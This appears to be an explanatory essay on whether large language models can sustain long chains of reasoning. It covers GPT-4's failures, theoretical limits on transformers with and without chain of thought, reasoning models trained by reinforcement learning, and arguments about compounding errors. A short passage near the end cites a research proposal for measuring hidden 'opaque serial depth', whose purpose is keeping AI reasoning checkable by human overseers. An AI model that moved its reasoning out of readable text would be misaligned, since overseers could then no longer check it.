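# Whether large language models can sustain long chains of reasoning

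## The claim about GPT-4 and the comparison with self-driving cars

A large language model is a computer program that, given an exam question, half of a computer program or the opening of a conversation, produces text that might plausibly come next. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released its model GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 earned the top mark in nine of the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school students take. GPT-4 also failed puzzles that a patient teenager can solve.

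Citing these failures, several critics argued that GPT-4 could get through a few familiar steps but could not finish a long piece of reasoning. Some compared it with self-driving cars, which drove well on mapped streets in good weather but got into trouble elsewhere. Other people expected the weakness to shrink as companies built larger models. The question matters beyond puzzles because a large program, a proof or a research project can take thousands of steps that depend on one another.

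### How a model writes, and what counts as a step

A large language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a common word or a short run of letters, digits or punctuation. As the programmer Steve Newman describes in *An Intuitive Explanation of Large Language Models*, the model takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. After "I had a happy" it might give "birthday" 80%, "surprise" 6% and "ukulele" 0.0001%. The software around the model picks one, usually with a little randomness for variety, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A 500-word answer takes at least 500 runs.

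Each run is a forward pass. Information flows one way through a fixed stack of layers, from the text to the probabilities, and the network cannot repeat layers when a token is hard. The word "the" gets as much computation as a digit that determines the result of a whole calculation. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, still name this as a possible limit on ordinary language models. According to Newman, the model has no memory between passes apart from the text itself, which has a maximum length called the context window. For the most advanced version of GPT-4, the context window was reportedly about 25,000 words, or 50 pages.

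In logic, a step of reasoning has a strict meaning. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas (2023) defines a proof as a sequence of inference steps. Each step derives a new result by applying a rule to the premises or to earlier results, and the rule must never lead from true statements to a false one. Most tests of language models use a looser unit, such as one multiplication, one legal move in a puzzle or one change to a program. Steps form a chain when later ones use the results of earlier ones, so an early mistake spoils the rest unless it is corrected.

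A model can take reasoning steps in two places, one of which is inside its network. Naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku takes both inside its network. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, its answer changed to Sacramento. The number of layers in a model limits how many such steps it can take in one pass.

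A model can also reason in the text it writes. In *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them*, Newman (2023) asked GPT-4 to add the number of letters in "Afghanistan", the number of signs of the zodiac and the number of astronauts who have set foot on the Moon. It wrote down 11, 12 and 12 and added them correctly to 35. When he told it to give only the final number, it answered 55, and on further tries 43 and 63. Intermediate steps that a model writes out and can then read back are called a chain of thought. Each written step becomes input for the next pass, so the chain can continue until the context window is full. The dispute is about whether the chain stays correct for that long.

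### The sceptical argument

Several people have made different versions of this argument. Newman suggested that GPT-4 has memorized a superhuman number of facts and patterns, and that it answers by blending them. This works whenever a problem breaks down into familiar parts, but fails when no stored pattern fits or when an early part of the answer has to anticipate a later one.

Newman's main example is the riddle about ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time. In the usual version, the goat can't be left alone with either of the others, and GPT-4 solved that version. Newman then changed the rules so that the cabbage couldn't be left with either of the others, but GPT-4 still took the goat first. He gave it a long series of hints, and it kept apologising and taking the goat first. When he finally ruled out the goat, it took the wolf, which left the goat with the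 cabbage.

The altered riddle has the same structure as the original, with two names swapped, so it still takes seven crossings. The length of the chain therefore cannot explain GPT-4's failure. When Newman restated the puzzle with the made-up words "bleem", "fleem" and "gleem", GPT-4 solved it. The familiar wording had led it to give the original riddle's answer. The failure is good evidence that GPT-4 relied on patterns, but rather weak evidence about how many steps of reasoning it could sustain.

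Newman also asked GPT-4 to choose three numbers that form a prime when written one after the other, a question he designed to require forethought. GPT-4 chose 2, 3 and 7 and wrongly identified 237 as prime. When he asked whether this was correct, it factored 237 into 3 × 79, a check it could do but had not done before answering. It then offered 231, which is also divisible by 3.

Newman gave two reasons to expect this kind of trouble. A model can only add to its text, not revise it, and most of the writing it learns from shows finished work without the false starts. He acknowledged that he had no credentials in AI and that he needed up to three attempts, rewording the question each time, to find a good example for each point. His cases show that such failures existed in April 2023 but give little evidence of how common they were.

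The example that best shows the mechanism comes from a 2023 talk at MIT by Sébastien Bubeck, a computer scientist at Microsoft, who mainly argued that GPT-4 deserves to be called "intelligent". The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport retold it in a 2024 blog post. Bubeck's team gave GPT-4 the equation 7\*4 + 8\*8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left to make the total 106. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer.

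A person would notice that the total has to rise by 14, that 14 is two sevens, and that the 4 must become a 6, which gives 42 + 64 = 106. No other single change works in whole numbers. The 7 would have to become 10.5, and either 8 would have to become 9.75.

A model that starts writing the new equation straight away copies the 7 and the multiplication sign. The next number has to be 6, but the model hasn't written down the difference of 14 or divided it by 7, so it must do all of that work in the single forward pass that produces the 6. If the pass falls short, the model is likely to copy the 4 from the question. It cannot erase the 4, so it can only change one of the eights, and no whole number works in place of either. If it had first written 106 − 92 = 14, then 14 / 7 = 2, then 4 + 2 = 6, each pass would have involved only an easy step.

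Bubeck himself commented that "the arithmetic is shaky". Newport argued that the task requires simulating the future, as does another of the team's tests, a poem whose last line reverses its first. GPT-4 began that poem with "I heard his voice across the crowd" and ended it with nonsense. A single wrong answer cannot show which explanation is right, since a slip in arithmetic and a lack of foresight would look the same in the output. The written report by Bubeck's team, which Newman quotes, put more weight on the mechanism and described next-word generation as a "local and greedy process". Under either explanation, the problem has three steps and tests whether a model does them in the right order before it gives an answer.

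Newport drew the most sweeping conclusion, writing that because the architecture is "static and feedforward", no amount of size or training will ever let such models truly plan. A reader replied under the post that this description applies only to the generation of a single token. Each token goes back into the input, which creates a loop, and a user can ask for a plan first and then for its execution. The reader was right about the mechanism, as Newman's Moon-walker sum shows, so Newport's argument from architecture fails as he stated it. Only tests can show how well models use the loop.

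Arkoudas accepted this, although his verdict on GPT-4 was the harshest of all. He wrote or altered 21 simple problems so that they could not have been in the model's training data. GPT-4 solved none of them, and he thought its explanations were worse than its answers. He also pointed out that, by results in the theory of computation, no algorithm can solve every reasoning problem. But he added that people can't either, so he declined to rule out in advance a language model that reasons as well as an average engineer. He thought such a model was implausible, but said that each system would have to be tested to find out.

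### How far ahead a single pass reaches

Researchers have since looked inside models for evidence of the planning that the critics thought they lacked. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They expected to find no plan for the rhyme, but the representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. When they suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they inserted one for "green", the line ended in "green". In the LessWrong discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers gave a simpler example, in which a model must already anticipate the word "astronomer" to begin its answer with "An".

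This ability is patchy. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) ran the same couplet through Gemma-2-2B, a small model, and found that it improvised, choosing its rhyme only at the last word. On short programming problems, it planned only some of the time. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) also found little deliberate preparation in small models and more in larger ones. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models planned further ahead when finding a path than when producing text from a formal grammar.

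The evidence fits the claim that language models sometimes look ahead a little, so it is false to say in general that they cannot. But a rhyme half a dozen tokens away is much closer than the end of a proof. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that critics often conflate how a model generates text with how it learns. Software that checks a model's output and backtracks may still recover the right plan if training has produced a good predictor, but it can do much less if training has failed to teach the model tasks in which an early token depends on a later one.

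### What the cars were supposed to show

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, compared language models to self-driving cars in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, as a check on his own optimism. He said that a Tesla looks as if it can do everything but clearly has a long way to go in reliability, and that OpenAI's models might be in a similar place. Patel asked what the best explanation would be if language models had produced little economic value by 2030. Sutskever did not expect that outcome, but he again named reliability, because people would still have to double-check every answer.

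He also rejected the premise that the models were bad at multi-step reasoning. He said they were quite good at it when allowed to write out their reasoning, though bad at it otherwise. He expected better models and special training to improve them a great deal. The evidence on GPT-4 partly supports him. *Benchmarking GPT-4 on Algorithmic* (2024) found that writing out intermediate steps raised GPT-4's accuracy, but mainly on formulas with few numbers and little nesting.

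The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew the opposite lesson from the same technology in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (2023). He focused on edge cases, unusual situations for which a system has little or no data. In 2016 he had already said that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but struggled with snow, rain or anything new to them. By 2023 California had allowed Cruise and Waymo to run cars around the clock across San Francisco. Within a week, one car got stuck in concrete and ten others stalled in a busy street after losing contact with their control centre. Marcus added that every "self-driving" vehicle on public roads still had a person on board or monitoring it remotely. He said all this should remind readers of language models, and he called for new methods instead of more data.

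Sutskever thought more work on the same technology would gradually reduce the errors, while Marcus thought they would never end because the world keeps producing situations that nobody has recorded. If Sutskever is right, a system should make occasional mistakes everywhere, but if Marcus is right, it should do well in familiar situations and badly in unfamiliar ones. Newman's altered riddle looks like the problem Marcus described. Marcus did concede in passing that snow and rain caused the cars fewer problems in 2023 than in 2016, which allows for a technology that works in more and more conditions but still has edge cases.

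### The case that scale would suffice

Scaling means training larger networks on more data with more computation. Patel's *Will scaling work?*, written near the end of 2023, presents the dispute over scaling as a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic. The Believer notes that benchmark performance had improved steadily while computation grew by eight orders of magnitude, and that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. GPT-4 was only about a hundredfold scale-up of GPT-3, and the Believer sees no reason why a hard ceiling, if one existed, would lie exactly between mediocre and advanced reasoning.

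The Believer's other argument is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, can build long chains of reasoning from shorter ones. Suppose a model completes a long proof, or a 500-line change to a program, once in a hundred tries. Rewarding that success can raise the rate to ten in a hundred and then to ninety, after which the developers move on to 1,000-line changes.

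The Skeptic answers that the benchmarks mostly test memory. On SWE-bench, where a model must make real software changes on its own, GPT-4 completed only 1.7% of the tasks at the time, and Anthropic's Claude 2 completed 4.8%. The text needed for much further scaling was running out, and reinforcement learning had so far only brought out abilities that models already had. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead by 2040 to AI that can automate most intellectual work, and a 30% chance that the Skeptic was right.

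The AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken made a simpler version of the optimistic case in a 2024 conversation with Patel. They said that models may fail at long tasks only because small errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, completes 15 steps in a row only 46% of the time. On this account, the model is no more likely to fail at step 15 than at step 1, and a modest gain in per-step accuracy would let it complete a much longer chain.

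Developers later used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" that write long chains of thought before they answer. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that another age of research would follow. Later success would therefore not necessarily prove right those who had bet on size alone.

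Not every failure proves the sceptics right, either. Even careful people succeed less often as tasks get longer, so a decline in a model's success rate doesn't support any view unless we know how steep a decline to expect. The views differ more clearly on where failures should appear and what should eliminate them. There is also a mixed case, in which models work well only under certain conditions but the range of those conditions keeps widening.

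| Kind of test | If reasoning is sustained | If reasoning is shallow | If the workable range keeps widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer chains | Success falls no faster than a steady per-step error rate implies | Success collapses beyond familiar lengths, although each step stays easy | The collapse remains, but newer systems reach it later |
| Larger models | Size brings longer chains, on new problems as well as old ones | Scores rise on familiar problems and hardly move on new ones | Size helps, but much of the gain comes from new training methods and tools |
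| Unfamiliar problems | New names or altered rules cost little accuracy | The model gives the answer to the familiar version | Changes that defeated GPT-4 stop mattering, while stranger ones still cause failures |
| Recovery from errors | The model finds and repairs its own mistakes | It repeats a mistake even after someone points it out | It repairs mistakes that a failed check exposes and misses many others |
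| Need for human help | People step in rarely, even on long and untidy tasks | People must check nearly everything outside routine work | People step in less on well-defined tasks and remain necessary elsewhere |

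## Deciding which system is being judged

GPT-4 got Newman's sum of letters, zodiac signs and astronauts right when it wrote down the three numbers first, and wrong when it had to answer at once. The network was the same both times, so anyone who claims that language models can or cannot sustain long chains of reasoning has to specify what the model may use. It may have to answer in a single forward pass, or a prompt may ask it to write out its steps. Its developers may have trained it to write long chains of thought, and may also let it run programs.

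### What a single pass can do

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the text collect information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms what it has collected. All positions do this at the same time, so a single pass can do many computations in parallel, but the number of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3) limits how many steps it can do in sequence.

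Some long problems suit this design. Suppose the task is to add a hundred numbers and give the remainder after dividing by seven. The order of the numbers doesn't matter, so the network can collect them all at once.

Suppose five cards lie in a row and the model gets a list of instructions for rearranging them. It has to name the card that ends up first.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
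| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first and second cards | B A C D E |
| Move the last card to the front | E B A C D |
| Swap the second and fourth cards | E C A B D |
| Reverse the first three cards | A C E B D |

The answer is A. A model that must answer in one pass is given the four instructions but has nowhere to write the right-hand column. If it follows the instructions one by one inside the network, each takes up at least one layer, so a long enough list uses up all the layers.

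A faster way is to merge neighbouring instructions. The first two together amount to "take the cards in the order fifth, second, first, third, fourth", and the other two amount to "third, fourth, first, second, fifth". Merging those two results gives the answer, so four instructions need two rounds of merging. A thousand instructions need ten rounds and a million need twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of instructions, but the number of layers stays fixed.

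TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve when the number of layers stays fixed and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length. NC¹ allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, as merging requires. David Barrington proved in 1986 that rearranging five items is among the hardest problems in NC¹, so a fixed number of layers could handle it only if TC⁰ and NC¹ were the same class. Most experts believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

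This limit applies only when lists can grow without bound. If each round of merging took four layers, a 96-layer network could complete 24 rounds, enough for about 16 million instructions. So the theorem can't explain why a large model fails on a list of twenty instructions, and such a failure reflects what the model learned in training.

Recent models still have odd gaps in ability when they must answer without a chain of thought (CoT). Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how well they do under that condition. In the LessWrong discussion of those estimates, a reader reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has trouble counting down while replacing every multiple of seven with a word, even for numbers below 100. This is one person's observation, but testing a two-digit number for divisibility by seven does not take a long chain of reasoning.

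### What written steps add

If the model may write down the order of the cards after each instruction, the length of the list matters much less. To produce the next row, the model only has to find the latest row and the next instruction, and copy five cards to their new places. Each pass reads the previous row as ordinary input, so all the model's layers are available again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth to zero.

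*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this to two school exercises, evaluating an arithmetic expression with brackets and solving a set of linear equations. Its proofs use whole numbers modulo a prime, which avoids decimals, and assume "log precision", meaning that the number of digits the network stores for each number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, then for any fixed number of layers there is a problem length at which no network of that depth can always give the right answer directly, even if its width grows polynomially with the length. If the network writes out a derivation first, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, with a fixed width.

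According to Feng and colleagues, these exercises are hard to answer directly because the work is hard to divide into parts that run at the same time, not because of the amount of calculation. They extended the positive result to dynamic programming, a broad family of methods that break a problem into smaller ones and reuse the answers. These methods can find, for example, the fewest edits that turn one word into another.

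Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how many written steps a model needs relative to the length of its input. The table gives their results, with rough step counts for an input of 1,000 tokens. The claims about what a model cannot do depend on standard conjectures such as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

| Written steps | For 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can then solve |
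|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰, so not the card task at every length |
| Logarithmic | about 10 | At most slightly more, with no known problem where so few steps help |
| Linear | about 1,000 | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can track, including the cards |
| Quadratic | about 1,000,000 | Also whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way roads |
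| Any polynomial number | varies | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results assume log precision and three other things: attention spreads evenly over the positions it selects and ignores the rest, a position cannot attend to itself, and the normalization between layers is a slightly generalized form of the one in ordinary transformers. The upper limits hold without these three. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably take too much computation to be practical. GPT-4's context window of about 25,000 words could have held only a small fraction of a million written steps.

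Li and colleagues made the more realistic assumption that numbers have a fixed precision, as they do on real hardware. Without written steps, such a network is even weaker than TC⁰, and on long enough inputs it cannot determine whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones. With T written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can, because each written token records the output of one gate. But their theorem allows a different network for every input length, with the circuit's wiring stored in the network's position encodings. It therefore guarantees that one network exists for lists of 100 instructions and another for lists of 1,000, but not that a single network can handle both.

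Longer chains also keep adding power, however long they already are. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves this for chains at least as long as the input. Raising the limit from r steps to r^1.01, or to r raised to any other exponent above 1, makes at least one previously unsolvable problem solvable. Earlier results could show such a gain only when the limit rose to r^9.

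So a feedforward architecture doesn't rule out long reasoning if the model can write out intermediate steps. But the theorems don't show whether any actual model has learned to reason this way. In each proof, the researchers choose the network's weights and every step is exactly right, whereas real models get their weights from training and have some chance of error on each token.

### Whether training finds the procedure

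Li and colleagues tested this on small networks that they trained from scratch on randomly generated problems, including rearranging five items. The networks solved the rearrangement task with written steps, but without them accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five items.

Training on written steps also gives the network the correct intermediate results, so the improvement might have come from extra information instead of extra computation. To check, the researchers trained other networks to predict the intermediate results but not read them back. On tasks that depend on order, these networks did much worse than the ones that could read their own steps. On sums modulo seven, where order doesn't matter, even shallow networks did well without a chain, at least for lists of moderate length.

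Feng and colleagues got similar results on different tasks. Networks that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, while those that wrote out derivations learned to solve the problems and could handle somewhat longer ones than they had trained on. In both sets of experiments, the networks learned a single task from correct worked solutions. GPT-4 learned mostly from ordinary text, so its chains could be much less dependable.

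Whether a procedure carries over to longer chains depends on the task. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights little by little to reduce errors. They proved that it can learn step-by-step procedures for problems conjectured to lie outside TC⁰. Training on short lists was enough for much longer ones when the task was like turning a dial with six positions. But when the network had to follow one item through a series of permutations, it could handle lists only a constant factor longer than those in training.

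The two tasks differ in how easily the network can find the instruction it needs. On the dial, exactly one turn leads from any given position to any other. But many different permutations move the second item to the fifth place, and these near matches draw attention away from the right instruction. Huang and colleagues also proved that a network can overcome this problem by training on its own correct chains of one length, which lets it learn to solve chains twice as long. By repeating this, it eventually reaches the longest problems the setup allows. Patel's invented Believer had similarly hoped in 2023 that success on short chains would provide the material for longer ones.

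A prompted chain of thought involves no such training. A user adds "let's think step by step" or shows the model a few worked examples, and the model relies on what it learned from ordinary text. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that examples help even when the reasoning in them is wrong. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a chain of thought is "constrained imitation", in which the prompt leads the model to reproduce the form of reasoning it has seen. The paper predicts that such chains will generalize poorly and that the model may imitate bad reasoning as fluently as good reasoning.

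But imitation of form can't be the whole explanation. In an experiment that Li and colleagues cite, a model that wrote a row of dots in place of its steps did no better than one that answered immediately. The dots gave the model as many extra passes as the steps would have, but carried no intermediate results. A model can also learn a sound procedure by imitation, as most pupils learn long division. For long chains, the procedure must still work on problems unlike the ones it was learned from.

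### Reasoning models and the question of scale

To train a reasoning model, developers usually start from a "base model" that has already learned to predict text. They give it problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics exercises or programming tasks with tests, and have it attempt each one many times. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. Nobody has to grade the individual steps. DeepSeek-R1 learned to write detailed chains of reasoning this way. Some developers also train models on long chains that stronger models have written.

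It isn't obvious why rewarding a model for its final answer should teach it to take good intermediate steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a puzzle in which the model sees the links of two separate chains of points in arbitrary order, gets a starting point, and must name the last point on the same chain. A one-layer transformer can do this if it writes down each point on the way. It can also earn the full reward by moving back and forth until it happens to reach the end.

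Reinforcement learning led the model to walk straight along the chain, but only when enough of the training examples started close to the end. The model could then also solve puzzles that started farther from the end. Without easy examples, it hardly changed even after an exponentially long time. This is probably because, over a long route, a single step has almost no influence on whether a clumsy walk ends in the right place, so the reward gives little guidance. The proof covers a much simplified network, though Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen language models on mathematics problems.

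This kind of training makes it harder to tell how much scale alone improved the models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as a larger model without reasoning training. GPT-5, which can write long chains of thought before answering, followed in August. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5. If so, GPT-5's progress came from something other than an increase in total training computation.

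OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show scores on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. One chart varies the amount of reinforcement learning and the other varies how long the model thinks before it answers. The computation axes have no numbers, but each appears to cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, longer thinking raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from roughly 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would have to increase about 10,000-fold to raise the score from 20% to 80%.

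The two effects are hard to separate because reinforcement learning makes long thinking useful. In an early comparison between a base model and a reasoning model, training improved the score a little for answers of the same length. It also let the model make good use of chains about 30 times as long, which improved the score much more. The extra tokens in those longer chains add to the cost of every question.

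Redwood Research reached a similar conclusion by estimating the time horizon of models that must answer immediately, in a single pass. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. For these models it has doubled about once a year, with estimates of the doubling time ranging from 246 to 387 days depending on the subject. An earlier estimate of the doubling time was 182 days for models that may write out their reasoning and use tools on software tasks. The two rates diverge after GPT-4, and Redwood Research attributes most of the progress since then to reasoning outside the single pass.

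The comparison is rough, because the two sets of tasks differ and some of the questions answered without a chain of thought test factual recall. Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, an earlier exercise restricted to easy mathematics problems, also relied on a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to estimate how long people would need. Even so, models have clearly improved at reasoning in a single pass. People who expected larger and better-trained networks to reason further were therefore partly right, but they were wrong if they expected size to account for most of the progress in long reasoning.

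Researchers also dispute whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new reasoning or only draws out what the base model could already do. In 2025 Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, giving each many attempts at every problem. The trained models did better when only one attempt was allowed, but with hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and sometimes overtook them. They concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to choose solutions they could already reach.

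Later that year, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* that longer training on more varied tasks produced a model that solved some problems its base model never solved, however many attempts it was given. Allowing hundreds of attempts also makes a base model look better than it is, because it can reach a short numerical answer by faulty reasoning. The analysis by Ran-Milo and colleagues partly supports both sides. In their puzzle, reinforcement learning amplifies a slight competence that the model must already have, but the resulting procedure works on longer problems.

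For long chains, the distinction matters less than it seems. Suppose a base model gets each step right 90% of the time and can't repair mistakes. It will complete a 100-step chain about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will succeed more than one time in three. Without an automatic way to pick out the one good attempt, nobody could have used the base model to solve the problem, even if one could say it was able to all along.

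### Too wide and too shallow

A popular argument from 2025 holds that their architecture will hold large language models back anyway. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027*, on LessWrong, divides human thought into two "complexity classes", deep and shallow. Lunt thinks language models are good only at shallow thinking, and predicted mainly for this reason that they would plateau. Lunt attributes their weakness at deep thinking to their architecture, saying in a section heading that "They're Too Wide". GPT-3, for example, represented every token with 12,288 numbers but had only 96 layers in which to process them.

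This is a fair description of a single pass. A reader replied in the discussion that models can use their chain of thought to make progress they can't make within one pass, and that this is probably sufficient with enough training. The theorems support this reply. With a polynomial number of written steps, even a shallow transformer can solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so limits on width and depth alone don't rule out deep thinking.

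Lunt granted that basically any architecture would work with enough scale, and shifted the objection to search. Lunt argued that every deep problem has its own exponentially large space of possibilities, that a model explores hardly any of that space in a chain of thought, and that progress on one problem doesn't necessarily help with the next. AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself Go, had to explore by playing a great many games against itself during training, and most problems are harder to simulate than a board game.

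This is a better argument, but it no longer depends on the width of the network. An exhaustive search through an exponentially large space is just as hopeless for a person or a conventional computer. People solve hard problems by finding shortcuts, and only tests on new problems can show whether language models find them too.

If written steps turn out to be a bottleneck, developers could build networks that pass their internal states forward without first turning them into text. The reader on LessWrong noted that various groups were working on such designs, which might start to become competitive in the next few years. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes measuring how far a design goes in that direction by the longest sequence of computation it can carry out between points where people can read what it is doing. In an ordinary transformer that writes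 out its thoughts, the number of layers limits this sequence. The motive for measuring it is safety, since nobody could check the hidden part of the reasoning by reading it.

### Adding tools

A model that can run programs can write a few lines of code that apply each instruction in turn, instead of moving the cards itself. The computer then does most of the execution, and it will carry out a million instructions without a mistake. The model still does most of the planning, and it has to understand the task, translate it correctly into code and notice if the output makes no sense.

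Tools also ease the limit of the context window. A harness can let a model save notes to a file and reopen them later, so it doesn't have to keep the whole chain in context. In theory, a transformer with an unlimited chain of thought can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Real context windows are limited, so external storage serves as the practical substitute.

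Whether using a code interpreter counts as cheating depends on what is being tested. If a psychologist wants to know whether the network can keep track of a long sequence by itself, the interpreter invalidates the experiment. An employer who wants a correct program has no more reason to take it away than to forbid an accountant a spreadsheet. But a tool helps only with steps that somebody can specify exactly. An interpreter can check that a program passes its tests, but it can't determine whether those are the right tests, or which of three half-formed ideas for a proof is worth another week of work.

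## Testing whether errors add up over many steps

Douglas and Bricken attributed failures on long tasks to small errors that accumulate, and researchers can test this explanation because it predicts specific numbers. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of earlier steps, and never repairs a mistake, it completes n steps with probability p^n. Setting p^n equal to 0.5 and solving for n gives the length it completes half the time, n = ln(0.5)/ln(p). At 99% accuracy per step, that is 0.693/0.01005, or about 69 steps.

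| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Each extra nine in per-step accuracy multiplies the length of the chain by ten, and halving the error rate roughly doubles it. Some people find this discouraging. A reader quoted in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, a LessWrong post, wrote that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat, yet would merely double the length of a model's coherent text. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. A rise from 99% to 99.5% looks like stagnation on a test of single steps, but it lengthens the chain from 69 steps to 138. They show that the length can keep doubling at a steady pace while the gains in per-step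 accuracy shrink.

### LeCun's argument and the reply

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the formula to argue that "Auto-Regressive LLMs", which write one token at a time, "are doomed". He said that every new token has some chance of taking the model outside the set of reasonable answers, so the chance of staying inside it falls exponentially with length if the errors are independent, which he called "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He presented the formula again at a New York University seminar in September 2025. He wrote on his slide that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

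Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the argument assumes the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. The algebra is correct if all three assumptions hold, so the dispute is about whether they describe real systems.

If the formula is applied to single tokens, an error rate of 1% would make half of all answers wrong by about the 70th token, or roughly the 50th word. For a reasoning model to write 10,000 tokens and still get the answer right half the time, it could make a fatal error on only about one token in 14,000. Either such models are extraordinarily accurate, or most of their errors don't make the final answer wrong.

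The reader quoted in *Contra LeCun* gave a plausible reason to expect errors to do lasting harm. A model learns from text that people wrote, and its own mistakes take it away from anything in that text. Chess books don't contain false reports that the queen has been captured, but a model that writes one by mistake continues as if it were true and soon suggests impossible moves. When the reader had GPT-4 play the chess program Stockfish, it made about two dozen legal moves, then lost track of its king and rooks. All three moves it then considered were illegal. The reader thought that preventing this would require an enormous collection of model mistakes with human corrections, and that such a collection was unlikely ever to exist.

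Another reader replied that a model can write down a wrong answer in its chain of thought and then correct it. The probability of error can therefore rise and then fall, so errors don't only accumulate. This is a good objection to the formula, but it doesn't show how often models recover. Reinforcement learning later supplied something like the missing collection of mistakes, because it trains a reasoning model on its own attempts, including the wrong ones.

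Even partial repair lets a model sustain much longer chains of reasoning. If a model makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the length it completes successfully half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Miranda suggests a model in which a system can leave the right track and return to it. With a 1% chance of leaving at each step and a 10% chance of returning, it would be on track about 91% of the time (10/11), no matter how long the run lasted. With no chance of returning, that share would fall towards zero. So writing one token at a time doesn't lead to exponential collapse unless errors go unrepaired.

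Miranda proposes an experiment to test which formula fits systems that use a program to check their proofs, but reports no results. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, claims to prove exponential decay, but the proof's assumptions already contain most of that conclusion. It assumes that the model follows a single path without backtracking, gets no outside signal that could remove its uncertainty, and loses a fixed share of the useful information at every step.

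*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reports that, on tasks that spell out the procedure to follow, accuracy was about 43 points lower when the procedure had 95 steps than when it had five. Once the models had given a wrong answer, they almost never gave the right one later in the same output. This measure probably understates how often models repair their errors, because it misses any error that a model fixed before it first gave an answer.

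A stronger model isn't necessarily better at correcting its own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison of three models that had to correct themselves without outside feedback. The strongest got 94% of the problems right and corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 got 66% right and corrected 26.8%. Perhaps the strongest model had only hard errors left to correct.

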